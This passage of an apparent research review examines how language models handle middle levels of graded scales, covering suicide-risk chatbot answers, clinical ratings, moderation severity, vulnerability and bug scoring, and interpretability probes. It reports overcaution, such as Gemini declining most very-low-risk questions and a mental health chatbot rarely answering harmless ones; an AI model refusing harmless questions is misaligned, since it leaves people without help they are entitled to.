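Gemini instead defaulted to not answering. It gave direct answers to only 25% of very-low-risk questions and 20% of high-risk ones. This made it safer with dangerous questions but less useful with harmless ones, and its results show no more sign than ChatGPT's of adjusting answers to the level of risk.

The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the models treated the levels alike. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions, and its averages imply there were four at the very low level, five at low, ten at medium, five at high and six at very high. With only four or five questions at a level, the test could easily miss a large difference, however often the researchers repeated each question.

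### Newer models and the same 30 questions

Stamatis and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-5 the questions, again 100 times each. The table shows how often each version gave a direct answer. The figures for low risk come partly from the published overall averages.

| Model | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 89% | 62% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 93% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
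| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 66% | 56% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 answered questions less often at each higher level of risk, a pattern that McBain and colleagues did not find in the 2024 models. GPT-5.2 showed a weaker decline. GPT-5.1, much like the older ChatGPT, answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones, and nearly all its very-high-risk answers were to one question, which it answered 81 times in 100. Because the results differ even among versions in the same series, failing to tell the middle levels apart does not seem to be a fixed property of language models.

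The same test included Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Ash mostly declined to answer, as Gemini had in 2024. It gave no direct answers to high-risk questions, and Stamatis and colleagues describe its responses as better matched to the clinicians' levels than GPT-5's. But it answered less often at the very low level (5% of the time) than at the low (27%) or medium (18%) levels.

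McBain's team repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared each company's public website with its programming interface, which developers use to build other products. The next table gives the share of direct answers across all five models, with the first row calculated from the published totals.

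| Risk of the question | Public website | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very low to medium | 84% | 93% |
| High | 48% | 80% |
| Very high | 5% | 25% |

The share fell as the risk rose on both routes, so on average these models treated high-risk questions differently from safer ones. The average may decline more smoothly than the results for any single model. Averaging five chatbots that each had one sharp boundary in a different place would also produce a gradual slope.

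The websites answered far fewer high-risk questions than the programming interfaces. Cantor and colleagues point out that a website can add instructions, filters and ready-made crisis messages. The risk level at which a chatbot stops answering therefore depends partly on the company's choices, and is weak evidence of how finely the model can judge risk.

The refusals of very-high-risk questions also look less dependable than they did in 2024, when the team tested models only through programming interfaces. The models refused all of these questions then, which McBain called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025). In 2026, the models tested through programming interfaces answered them a quarter of the time. The new group included Grok and Llama, so this does not show that any one company's models became less safe. Gemini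 no longer refused most questions, and gave direct answers 77% of the time on its website and 71% through the programming interface.

### When models have to rate the risk

Studies that ask a model to rate risk come closer to testing whether it can tell the levels apart. In *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025), Lauderdale and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini four vignettes about fictional US veterans. Each model rated every veteran ten times, from 1 (low risk) to 9 (high risk), using a guide from the Veterans Health Administration. The researchers compared the ratings with those of 42 mental health clinicians.

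For acute risk, meaning danger within minutes to days, the models' combined rating was 8.2 for the most acute veteran, compared with the clinicians' 8.7, and 7.6 for the least acute, compared with 5.8. The larger error was overrating a middle case, since the clinicians placed the least acute veteran at intermediate risk and the other three at high risk. The models' narrower range resembles the pull towards the centre described earlier, but the study had no mild case.

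The smaller error came from one old model, ChatGPT-3.5, whose 40 acute ratings averaged 7.05 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If it answered in whole numbers, it must have given 38 sevens and two eights across the four veterans. Without ChatGPT-3.5, the average for the most acute veteran would be about 8.7 or 8.8, which matches the clinicians' rating. The other two models overrated the intermediate veteran by about two points, and ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four veterans every time.

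The ratings of chronic risk, which lasts longer, give some evidence that the models overrate milder cases. They rated the veteran with the lowest chronic risk at 5.2, compared with the clinicians' 3.3. Their ratings of the other three veterans, including the one with the highest chronic risk, did not differ significantly from the clinicians'.

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used 100 real transcripts from a German crisis text line for young people, aiming for 25 at each of four levels. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, decided whether each of 16 risk factors was present, and the weighted total determined the level. The table gives level recall for three kinds of prompt, at the setting with the least randomness.

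| Prompt | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 93% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| With examples | 50% | 42% | 48% | 31% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 50% | 40% | 23% | 30% |

(A recall of exactly 50% is impossible with 25 transcripts, so the groups used for scoring must have differed slightly from the planned ones.)

None of the three rows is U-shaped. With questions only, the model put about 60 of the 100 transcripts at the lowest level because it missed important risk factors. It recognised only 4% of the suicide plans that the human raters found. A plan adds three points to the total, and the moderate level spans only four points and the high level three, so missing one plan can easily lower a person's rating by a level.

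With examples in the prompt, the model put about 70 transcripts at the two middle levels. Its recall was lowest at the very high level, and its recall at moderate was close to its recall at low and high. But a "moderate" rating was very weak evidence that a case was moderate, because the model gave it to 42% of the moderate cases and 33% of all the others. It gave "low" to 50% of the low-risk cases and only 8% of the others. Thomas and colleagues are therefore right that the model was close to guessing at the moderate level.

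The human raters also agreed less on the middle levels. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for low risk, 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. Some of the model's difficulty with moderate cases may therefore come from uncertain labels.

In an experiment with synthetic journal entries, the largest problem was at the bottom of the scale. For *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) had five clinicians sort 125 entries into no, low, moderate or high risk. The researchers then combined the ratings of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

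| Source of rating | No risk | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' consensus | 55 | 20 | 31 | 19 |
| Combined models | 31 | 40 | 34 | 20 |

The combined models did worse at the "no risk" level than at the other three levels taken together. They chose "no risk" only 31 times, so they rated at most 31 of the 55 no-risk entries correctly, a recall of at most 56%. At least 24 of their 43 errors were therefore no-risk entries rated too high. That leaves at most 19 errors among the other 70 entries, an average recall of at least 73%.

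Most of the errors did not affect the decision to intervene. Holley and colleagues counted moderate and high risk as calling for intervention, and low and no risk as not calling for it. The models agreed with the clinicians on whether to intervene for 92% of the entries, and on the exact level for 66%. They missed three entries that called for intervention and flagged seven that did not. The models might do worse on real journals, because GPT-4o Mini, one of the five models, wrote the entries.

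In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) turned the past experiences of 52 people into vignettes. GPT-4 agreed with the participants' own four-level severity ratings in 80% of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 78%. The study gives no separate results for each level, so it adds little about individual levels. The participants' ratings also reflect how much danger they thought they had been in, which may differ from a clinician's view.

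Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026), in *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, examined Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to 60 vignettes at three levels: distress without suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts without a plan, and imminent risk. The replies included elements such as crisis resources more often as the risk rose, and gave advice on coping skills only at the lowest level. However, the model overlooked suicidal thoughts in an ambiguous middle-level vignette that expressed them indirectly. The replies generally varied with the level of risk, but the study did not ask the model to name a level, so it doesn't provide recall for each level.

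### Does the research show a consistent pattern?

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, June 2026) reviews 11 studies. It reports that, across four studies comparing chatbots with clinical judgement, results were adequate at the extremes but showed "systematic failure at intermediate risk levels". The studies it describes do not support such a general claim.

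McBain and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots have trouble with the middle levels, but the study measured whether chatbots answered, not how they rated risk. Lauderdale and colleagues found only one overrated intermediate case, and they also found a difference at the highest risk level. The third study, *Beyond human expertise* (Elyoseph and Levkovich, 2023), asked an early version of ChatGPT about a hypothetical patient and varied two risk factors. The review reports that ChatGPT seriously underestimated the risk in the high-risk versions, so the error was at an extreme. The review's other rating studies also varied risk factors in vignettes, and they mainly report whether ChatGPT's ratings were too high or too low.

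The review also includes a test of 29 commercial mental health chatbots in simulated suicidal crises, and none responded adequately. This is hard to reconcile with adequate performance at the top of the scale, although a chatbot could recognise a crisis and still respond badly to it.

Elbarbary and colleagues suggest that chatbots pull their risk estimates towards the average. That would lower accuracy at the ends of the scale first, so it cannot explain good results at the ends and poor results in the middle. McBain's 2024 results are better explained by chatbots refusing to answer above a risk level near the top of the scale, which they could do even if they judged the middle levels well.

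## Do content severity ratings and risk scores show the same pattern?

Outside medicine, the level that models default to varies by task. Language models rated software vulnerabilities too high and almost never recognised the mild ones, while two small models put about two-thirds of ordinary bug reports at the second-lowest of four levels. Ratings of harmful content are closer to U-shaped, but few studies publish them by level, because most moderation tests only require models to judge whether a text is safe.

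### A severity scale for harmful content

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines a severity scale for chatbot replies to harmful requests, with level 0 for safe replies and levels 1 to 4 for increasingly harmful ones. Each of 11 topics has its own rules, but all the rules draw on the same seven questions. These include whether the reply only discusses something harmful or explains how to do it, whether it targets one person or a whole group, and whether it includes a warning.

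Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get hold of another person's passport details. Under the rules for invasions of privacy, the levels are roughly:

- 0: the chatbot refuses
- 1: it discusses the subject without giving instructions
- 2: it gives general instructions
- 3: it gives detailed instructions
- 4: it gives instructions that the person could act on straight away, and that could harm many people

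People can reasonably disagree about the border between levels 2 and 3 because it depends on how much detail counts as "detailed". At least three people labelled each of 200 replies, and their agreement was 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Commercial tools use similar scales. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* describes a text classifier that rates content from 0 to 7 and can merge neighbouring ratings, leaving only 0, 2, 4 and 6. The customer chooses a threshold. At "medium", the default for sexual content and self-harm, the filter flags everything of medium severity or above. Confusing low with medium therefore changes whether the filter flags the content, but confusing medium with high does not.

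Some tools have fewer levels. *LionGuard 2*, a multilingual moderation tool from 2025, has two levels of harm for hateful, sexual and self-harm content, but none for insults or violence, so those two categories have no middle level for a model to misjudge.

### Most moderation tests ask for a yes or no

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites ten earlier works on moderation tests and describes all of them as yes-or-no tasks. It names only two that include severity labels, one of which is BingoGuard. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven benchmarks and converts them all to "flag" or "do not flag". Most of the benchmarks in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) are also yes-or-no. One of the moderators it tests, Qwen3Guard, can label content "controversial", but the scoring counts that middle label as either safe or unsafe. These papers don't cover the whole field, but they suggest that graded tests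 are rare.

BingoGuard's test of 988 replies is one of the exceptions. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged a reply as unsafe and how well two models identified its exact severity level. For the exact levels, Yin and colleagues report only F1, which combines recall and precision.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, share flagged as unsafe | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
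| GPT-4o, F1 for the exact level | 53.3% | 31.5% | 37.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o with five examples, F1 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 41.5% | 64.5% |
| BingoGuard's own 8B model, F1 | 73.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o's F1 scores form a U across the four harmful levels, but the border effect alone could produce this. In the noisy-judge model, with four equally common levels, a judge with an F1 of about 55% at the ends has only about 27% in the middle. GPT-4o did slightly better than that. We also cannot tell from F1 scores which levels GPT-4o chose instead, so we don't know whether it had a default level. The scores of the model that Yin and colleagues trained on their own scale do not form a U.

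The yes-or-no results look quite different because, like the chatbots' refusals to answer questions about suicide, they reflect a single cut-off, which for GPT-4o lies around level 2. A moderator's confidence that a reply is unsafe is no substitute for a severity rating. Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, gave an average probability of over 90% at every harmful level. (This average apparently covers only the replies it flagged, since it flagged just 10% of those at level 1.)

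Ding and colleagues compared strict and loose rules for what counts as safe, using 4,000 prompts and replies rated on five levels from benign to extreme. The strict rule treats only benign items as safe, while the loose rule also accepts those of low and moderate severity. Even with a separate cut-off for each rule, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose rule than under the strict one.

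Part of that drop comes from the mix of cases. Half of the items are unsafe under the strict rule but only a quarter under the loose one, so the same rate of false alarms reduces precision more. A moderator that caught 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would see its F1 fall from 90% to 82%, even though its error rates stayed the same. The rest of the drop suggests that Qwen3Guard separates benign content from harmful content better than it separates moderate from high severity.

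Three other studies give only partial evidence about default levels:

- *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) compared five models with young people's own ratings of Chinese remarks as low, medium or high risk. Models generally had their best F1 at low risk, but F1 tends to be higher for common levels, so this does not prove a low default. With a plain prompt, three of the five models were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.
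- GPT-4o rated the harm in *MME-Safety* (2026), a collection of risky images and text, from 0 to 10. It put 46% of the samples between 4 and 6. This could be a central default, or the samples could really be moderately harmful. Only a comparison with human ratings could tell these apart.
- In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the gold labels marked 7.5% of online comments as toxic. Claude Haiku's verbal ratings allowed a choice between flagging 22.3% of comments and flagging only the 0.9% it called "very toxic". Haiku had therefore put about a fifth of all comments between those two cut-offs, nearly three times as many as were toxic at all. This is a default to a middle level. A score from 0 to 100 allowed a cut-off that flagged exactly 7.5%, and kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

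### Hate speech ratings that skip the middle

Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that models skip middle answers when they rate content. They asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine of the questions had five possible answers, and the tenth, an overall question about hate speech, had three.

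The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical method that treats a rating scale as a series of steps. The formula gives the odds that a rater chooses answer k rather than the answer just below it:

log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, α is how reluctant the rater is to flag anything, and τ_k is the height of step k. On a scale that works properly, each step is higher than the one before.

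On a question with three answers, if θ − δ − α is 0 for a comment and the two steps have heights of −1 and 1, the rater gives the middle answer 58% of the time and each end answer 21% of the time. If the heights are 1 and −1, the middle answer falls to 16% and each end answer rises to 42%. With the steps in this reversed order, the middle answer is never the most likely one, however mild or hateful the comment.

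The models' steps were in the right order for several milder questions, such as those about respect and humiliation. The steps had no consistent order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the models did not use the five answers as five distinct levels.

People have the same difficulty, so this is weak evidence of a fault specific to language models. The human answers to these three questions had already been reduced to yes or no in the dataset, for genocide because the original five answer options did not work properly. A comment usually either calls for genocide or does not, and it is hard to say what a middle answer would mean.

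The models had no single default across the ten questions. All nine flagged comments more readily overall than the median human rater, and were especially quick to call a comment hate speech. But they were generally more reluctant than expected to give high ratings for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally and apply the hate speech label more broadly.

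Agreement scores would not have revealed the disordered steps. The models agreed with each other fairly well about violence (0.758 on the same measure as above). They also ranked the comments for hate speech much as people did, with a correlation of 0.916 between the models' scores and people's.

### Software vulnerabilities: a high default

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates security flaws in software from 0 to 10, and companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. An assessor makes eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much private data the flaw exposes, and a fixed formula turns these into a score. A score of 0 is rated "none", 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

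Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to rate 240 reports of flaws in real software. Outside researchers had submitted the reports to a bug bounty programme, and the gold labels were the ratings that the researchers and the software's makers had agreed on. The most accurate combinations of model and prompt chose the right level for 49.6% of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%.

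The errors were concentrated at the bottom of the scale. With one worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Recall for the medium and high levels ranged from 34% to 68%. Seven of the eight models overused "high", choosing it up to 123 times when 77 flaws were high-severity. The models varied much more in how often they chose "critical". Qwen2.5-7B chose it twice, so it found at most 2 of the 43 critical flaws, while GPT-3.5 chose it 46 times.

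So the default rating is usually the second-highest level, not the top one. The border effect cannot explain the missing low ratings. Low is the widest band on the scale, at almost four points, and the only level below it, "none", has just one case in this test. Random error should therefore have left many low-severity flaws correctly rated as low.

A more convincing explanation, from Feng and colleagues, is that a model needs only one plausible attack to give a high rating but must rule out anything worse to give a low one. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what the attacker might do next. The agreed rating for exposure of private data was "none" because the flaw itself revealed nothing, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". People who write these reports also have a reason to stress the worst case, since more serious flaws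 usually earn larger rewards.

These results mostly describe older models, such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 on only four reports. It avoided the older models' arithmetic mistakes, but in one case it assumed that an attacker could take over an account, which the report did not claim. Four reports are too few to show whether newer models still default to high ratings.

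The gold labels are uncertain too. For three of those four flaws, the US government's National Vulnerability Database had published a different score from the agreed one. In the account case, the two scores were 3.5 (low) and 8.1 (high).

Models can also have trouble with the middle level within one of the eight judgements, several of which use the levels "none", "low" and "high". In *From Description to Score* (2025), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues tested six models on more than 31,000 short descriptions of flaws. The models had difficulty separating "low" from "none" in one judgement and "low" from "high" in another. They also tended to favour whichever answer was most common. This differs from the upward default that Feng and colleagues found, perhaps because short database entries contain less speculation about what an attacker could do.

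### Bug reports: the same data, opposite patterns

Teams grade most software bugs on simpler scales than they use for security flaws. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) uses four levels. A trivial bug is cosmetic, a minor one is an inconvenience, a major one breaks an important function, and a critical one causes a crash, data loss or a security problem. The researchers tested two small models on 2,000 reports about the programming tool Eclipse, with about 500 at each level. They also tested versions of the models trained on 16,000 other samples.

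| Model | Trivial | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 4% | 83% | 45% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 13% | 89% | 37% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on bug reports | 55% | 49% | 71% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on bug reports | 83% | 21% | 33% | 69% |

Without extra training, both models rated most of the 2,000 reports "minor" (1,276 for Llama and 1,353 for Qwen). The ratings form a lopsided inverted U that peaks below the centre of the scale. However, the scoring program recorded "minor" whenever it could not find a valid level in an answer. The researchers did not keep the original answers, so some of the "minor" ratings may come from the program rather than the models.

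After training, the two models erred in opposite ways. Llama chose "major" too often, 866 times in all. Qwen chose the ends of the scale too often, rating 279 of the 491 minor bugs as trivial and 242 of the 505 major bugs as critical.

Qwen missed 17% of the trivial bugs and 31% of the critical ones, but 79% of the minor bugs and 67% of the major ones. The border effect doesn't fully explain this gap, because given the error rates at the two extremes, random error alone would make Qwen miss only about 48% of the bugs at each middle level. This is one of the clearest examples outside medicine of a model judging the middle levels less accurately than the extremes.

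But Llama had the same training data, the same prompt and nearly the same settings, and its recall was highest at a middle level, so the task does not always produce the pattern. Kanatov and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance variation in training might explain part of the difference between the models. The labels are also unreliable, since earlier research found that about half of duplicate bug reports had conflicting severities.

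These studies cover flaws and bugs, not security incidents such as a break-in that is still under way. Someone grading an incident has to consider what the attacker has already done and which systems are at risk, so the results may not apply to incidents.

### Scores from model judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. There is little evidence about individual scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that one judge tended to give 4 out of 5, which is above the midpoint. Zhang and colleagues, who found that scores for the clock drawings defaulted to the middle of the scale, cite other studies in which judges also avoided extreme scores.

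Neither finding gives level recall, because a judge that often answers 4 may be too generous or may be grading answers that mostly deserve a 4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking only the judge's most likely score often gave different answers the same score. Averaging over all the possible scores picked up slight preferences that were otherwise missed. These ties show that single scores are coarse, but not which scores judges overuse.

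### Does instruction tuning push answers to the extremes?

One proposed explanation for skipped middle levels goes back to *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several models on US census data. Developers train a base model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, which is called instruction tuning.

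In the main task, a model judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, such as age and place of birth. These facts rarely determine the answer, so a well-calibrated model should often give a probability in the middle of the range. The researchers offered two answers, A and B, and used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its risk score.

The base models' scores clustered around 50%, while the instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22. Both had an AUROC of 0.86, so instruction tuning had spread the scores out, like the estimates of the imaginary judge described earlier, without improving the ranking.

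The extreme scores depended on the multiple-choice format. When Cruz and colleagues asked for a probability as a number instead, most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 24 to 5 percentage points, while its AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found poor calibration alongside often good ranking, on a larger set of tasks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews several studies in which training after the base stage made calibration worse. One suspected cause is that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. The paper also describes base models as generally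 well calibrated when they predict the next word, whereas Cruz and colleagues found them underconfident when predicting people's incomes.

These results are about probabilities, so they don't directly explain why models skip levels. If a hospital converted a model's probability of an emergency into four levels with cut-offs at 20, 50 and 80%, scores near 0 and 100% would leave the middle levels almost empty. But most of the studies described so far asked the model to choose a level directly. A very confident model necessarily gives an extreme score when there are only two possible answers, but with four levels it can be 99% sure of a middle level such as C. Instruction tuning could therefore make a model more certain of its chosen level without moving that level towards either end.

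The results by level do not suggest that instruction tuning generally pushes ratings to the ends of the scale. The two small models that defaulted to "minor" were instruction-tuned. Kanatov and colleagues produced the version of Qwen that leaned towards both ends by training the base model directly on bug reports, without instruction tuning.

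## Does the model lose track of urgency, or only fail to report it?

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three chatbots usually chose the wrong level for an asthma patient when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care every time in free text. The letter format might change how a model judges a case, or the model might judge the case the same way in both formats and then convert its judgement to the wrong level. The second fault should be easier to repair, because the model already has the information it needs.

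The answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so researchers have begun to examine what happens inside models as they process a case. They use open models because companies such as OpenAI do not let outsiders inspect the internal workings of theirs.

### Reading a model's internal state

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers (2,560 in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google). These lists hold what the model has computed so far, but a single number rarely has an obvious meaning.

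A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a label, such as "emergency", from one of these lists of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using cases with known labels, then test the formula on cases they held back. If it predicts those labels well, the lists contain information about the label.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries in the longer list features. A feature is more likely than a number in the original list to respond to something recognisable. For example, one feature in Gemma 3 4B responds most strongly to the word "blood" in "white blood cell count".

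In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used both tools on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They gave the models the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, reworded as a patient might put them. Each model answered every case once by letter and once in free text. The case text was the same both times, and the instruction to choose a letter came after it. Two other language models converted the free-text replies to letters, and a reply counted as correct only if both chose an accepted level.

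### Where the urgency signal fades

The probe's task was to identify the 28 vignettes for which D, "emergency department now", is an accepted answer. It used features from either the whole case text or the answer point, the last token before the model's reply. The table shows the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Case text, both formats | Answer point, letter | Answer point, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
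| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Emergency status is easy to read from the case text in all three models and harder at the answer point, although the drop in Gemma 3 4B is small enough to be chance. The results for the two formats had to match in the case text, because the models process text from left to right and an instruction that follows the case cannot change the numbers they computed for it.

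At the answer point, the internal state has more to do with the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had identified three features in each model that respond to medical text, and these were at zero there in all 60 cases. In the two Gemma models, features that respond most strongly to the answer instructions made up over 91% of the measured direct effect on the choice of letter. They also used a tool from Anthropic that turns an internal state into a written description. At the end of the case text, its descriptions of Gemma 3 12B were mainly about medicine in every case, but at the answer point they were mainly about the test, for example "Structured quiz format with answer choices, requiring a single lettered answer".

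The probe results do not fit well with the idea that the quiz format makes the models lose track of urgency. The urgency signal is about as weak at the answer point in free text, where there are no letters to choose from. It also holds up best in Gemma 3 4B, the model that does worst when answering by letter.

Qwen is the hardest case to explain. The probe found no sign of emergency status at the point where Qwen answers, yet Qwen chose an accepted letter for 75% of the vignettes, including 5 of the 8 that should be managed at home. Some information about urgency must have reached its answers. The probe could have missed it because the features reproduce Qwen's internal state with an error of about 34%. Qwen might also retrieve the information from the case text in its last five layers, after the layer the researchers examined.

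### How a small model missed "24–48 hours"

The clearest error at a middle level came from Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how many answers the two Gemma models got right for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level. The last column also covers the 30 vignettes that accept either of two neighbouring levels.

| Model and format | A (8 cases) | B (8) | C (10) | D (4) | Accuracy, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
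| Gemma 3 4B, letter | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, free text | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, letter | 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 81.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, free text | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 71.7% |

When the 4B model answered by letter, it got only 10% of the C cases right, and it chose B, "a few weeks", for at least eight of the ten. When it answered in free text, it got 80% of them right. It also got six of the eight B cases right in free text, so it was not simply defaulting to C.

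So the model could tell B from C in free text, but when it answered with a letter, it rated nearly all the cases from both levels B. This looks more like a badly placed cut-off than an inability to rank the cases. Alternatively, writing a reply may give the model more steps to work out the answer, while a letter has to come immediately. The evidence is also thin, because the ten C vignettes describe only five patients, each in two versions.

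The 4B model got nearly all the A and D cases wrong in both formats, so these results do not form a U, with high accuracy at the end levels and low accuracy in the middle.

Free text also made the other two models less accurate. Gemma 3 12B did best at B and C when it answered by letter, and free text lowered its score at both levels and at D. Qwen's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 68%, although that difference could be due to chance. Requiring a letter therefore does not, in general, reduce accuracy at the middle levels.

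### A preference for a letter or for an answer?

The 4B model might have favoured the letter B, or it might have favoured the option "see a doctor in a few weeks", whatever its letter. The original test cannot distinguish between these explanations because that option is always B. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore reran the test with all 23 other ways of assigning the four options to the four letters, which gave 1,380 responses for each model.

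Suppose one of these shuffles puts "24–48 hours" under B and "a few weeks" under D. A model that habitually chooses B will now recommend 24–48 hours, while a model that favours "a few weeks" will switch to D. Over all 23 shuffles, a model that chose purely by letter would give the original letter every time but the original answer in only 5 shuffles, or 22%. For a model that chose purely by answer, these percentages would be reversed.

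| Model | Same letter as before | Same answer as before | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.4% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.8% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 75.4% |

None of the models tended to stick with a letter regardless of the answer it labeled. They repeated the original letter about as often as expected if they were choosing only by answer, and they kept the original answer much more often than they repeated the letter.

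But the 4B model changed its answer in more than a third of the shuffles, and its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. If it had only been favoring a particular answer, its accuracy would have stayed at 55.0%. Something about the original layout, with urgency rising from A to D, must have moved some of its answers to the wrong level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the model leans towards "24–48 hours" and that the original layout diverted this preference to the wrong letter. They do not know what inside the model causes this.

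The higher accuracy of 69.8% does not prove that the model judged urgency well, because always choosing "24–48 hours" would score 63%, which is within the margin of error. Even after shuffling removed an obstacle created by the test, the model chose the emergency department, the top level, in only 2 of 1,380 answers, although it is the only accepted answer for four of the vignettes.

### Readable is not the same as used

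A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it to answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 4B. They switched off the three features most closely tied to the letter format and, in a separate test, pushed the whole internal state away from that format. At most 2 of the 60 answers changed, and both stayed within the accepted range.

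This is weak evidence that the features are unimportant, because the changes were small. Switching off the three features changed the internal state by only 0.4% on average, and the strongest push changed it by about 7%.

The near-perfect AUROC in the case text may also be too high. The researchers tested the probe on each vignette after training it on the other 59. Those 59 always included the other version of the same case, with the same gold label, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the illness. Probes often work less well on new material. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes trained to detect whether a medical answer is correct worked within one set of questions but carried over unevenly to others.

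The main limitation for the middle levels is that emergency status is a two-way label. The probe only had to separate the 28 vignettes that accept D from the rest, and 24 of those 28 also accept C. It never had to tell B from C, where the 4B model made its errors. A secondary check on all four levels found an average AUROC of at least 0.976 in the case text, so each level's AUROC must be at least 0.90, even if the other three were perfect. The middle levels therefore seem to be readable too, although the paired vignettes may inflate this result as well.

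Two other studies have used probes on graded scales. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models rate news summaries from 1 to 5 and trained probes to predict experts' ratings. Gemma 3's coherence ratings scored 0.50 for agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a probe using 74 of the model's features scored 0.68. The probes usually did better than the models' ratings. But they were trained on 1,280 expert ratings, so part of their advantage may come from learning where experts draw the line between one score and the next.

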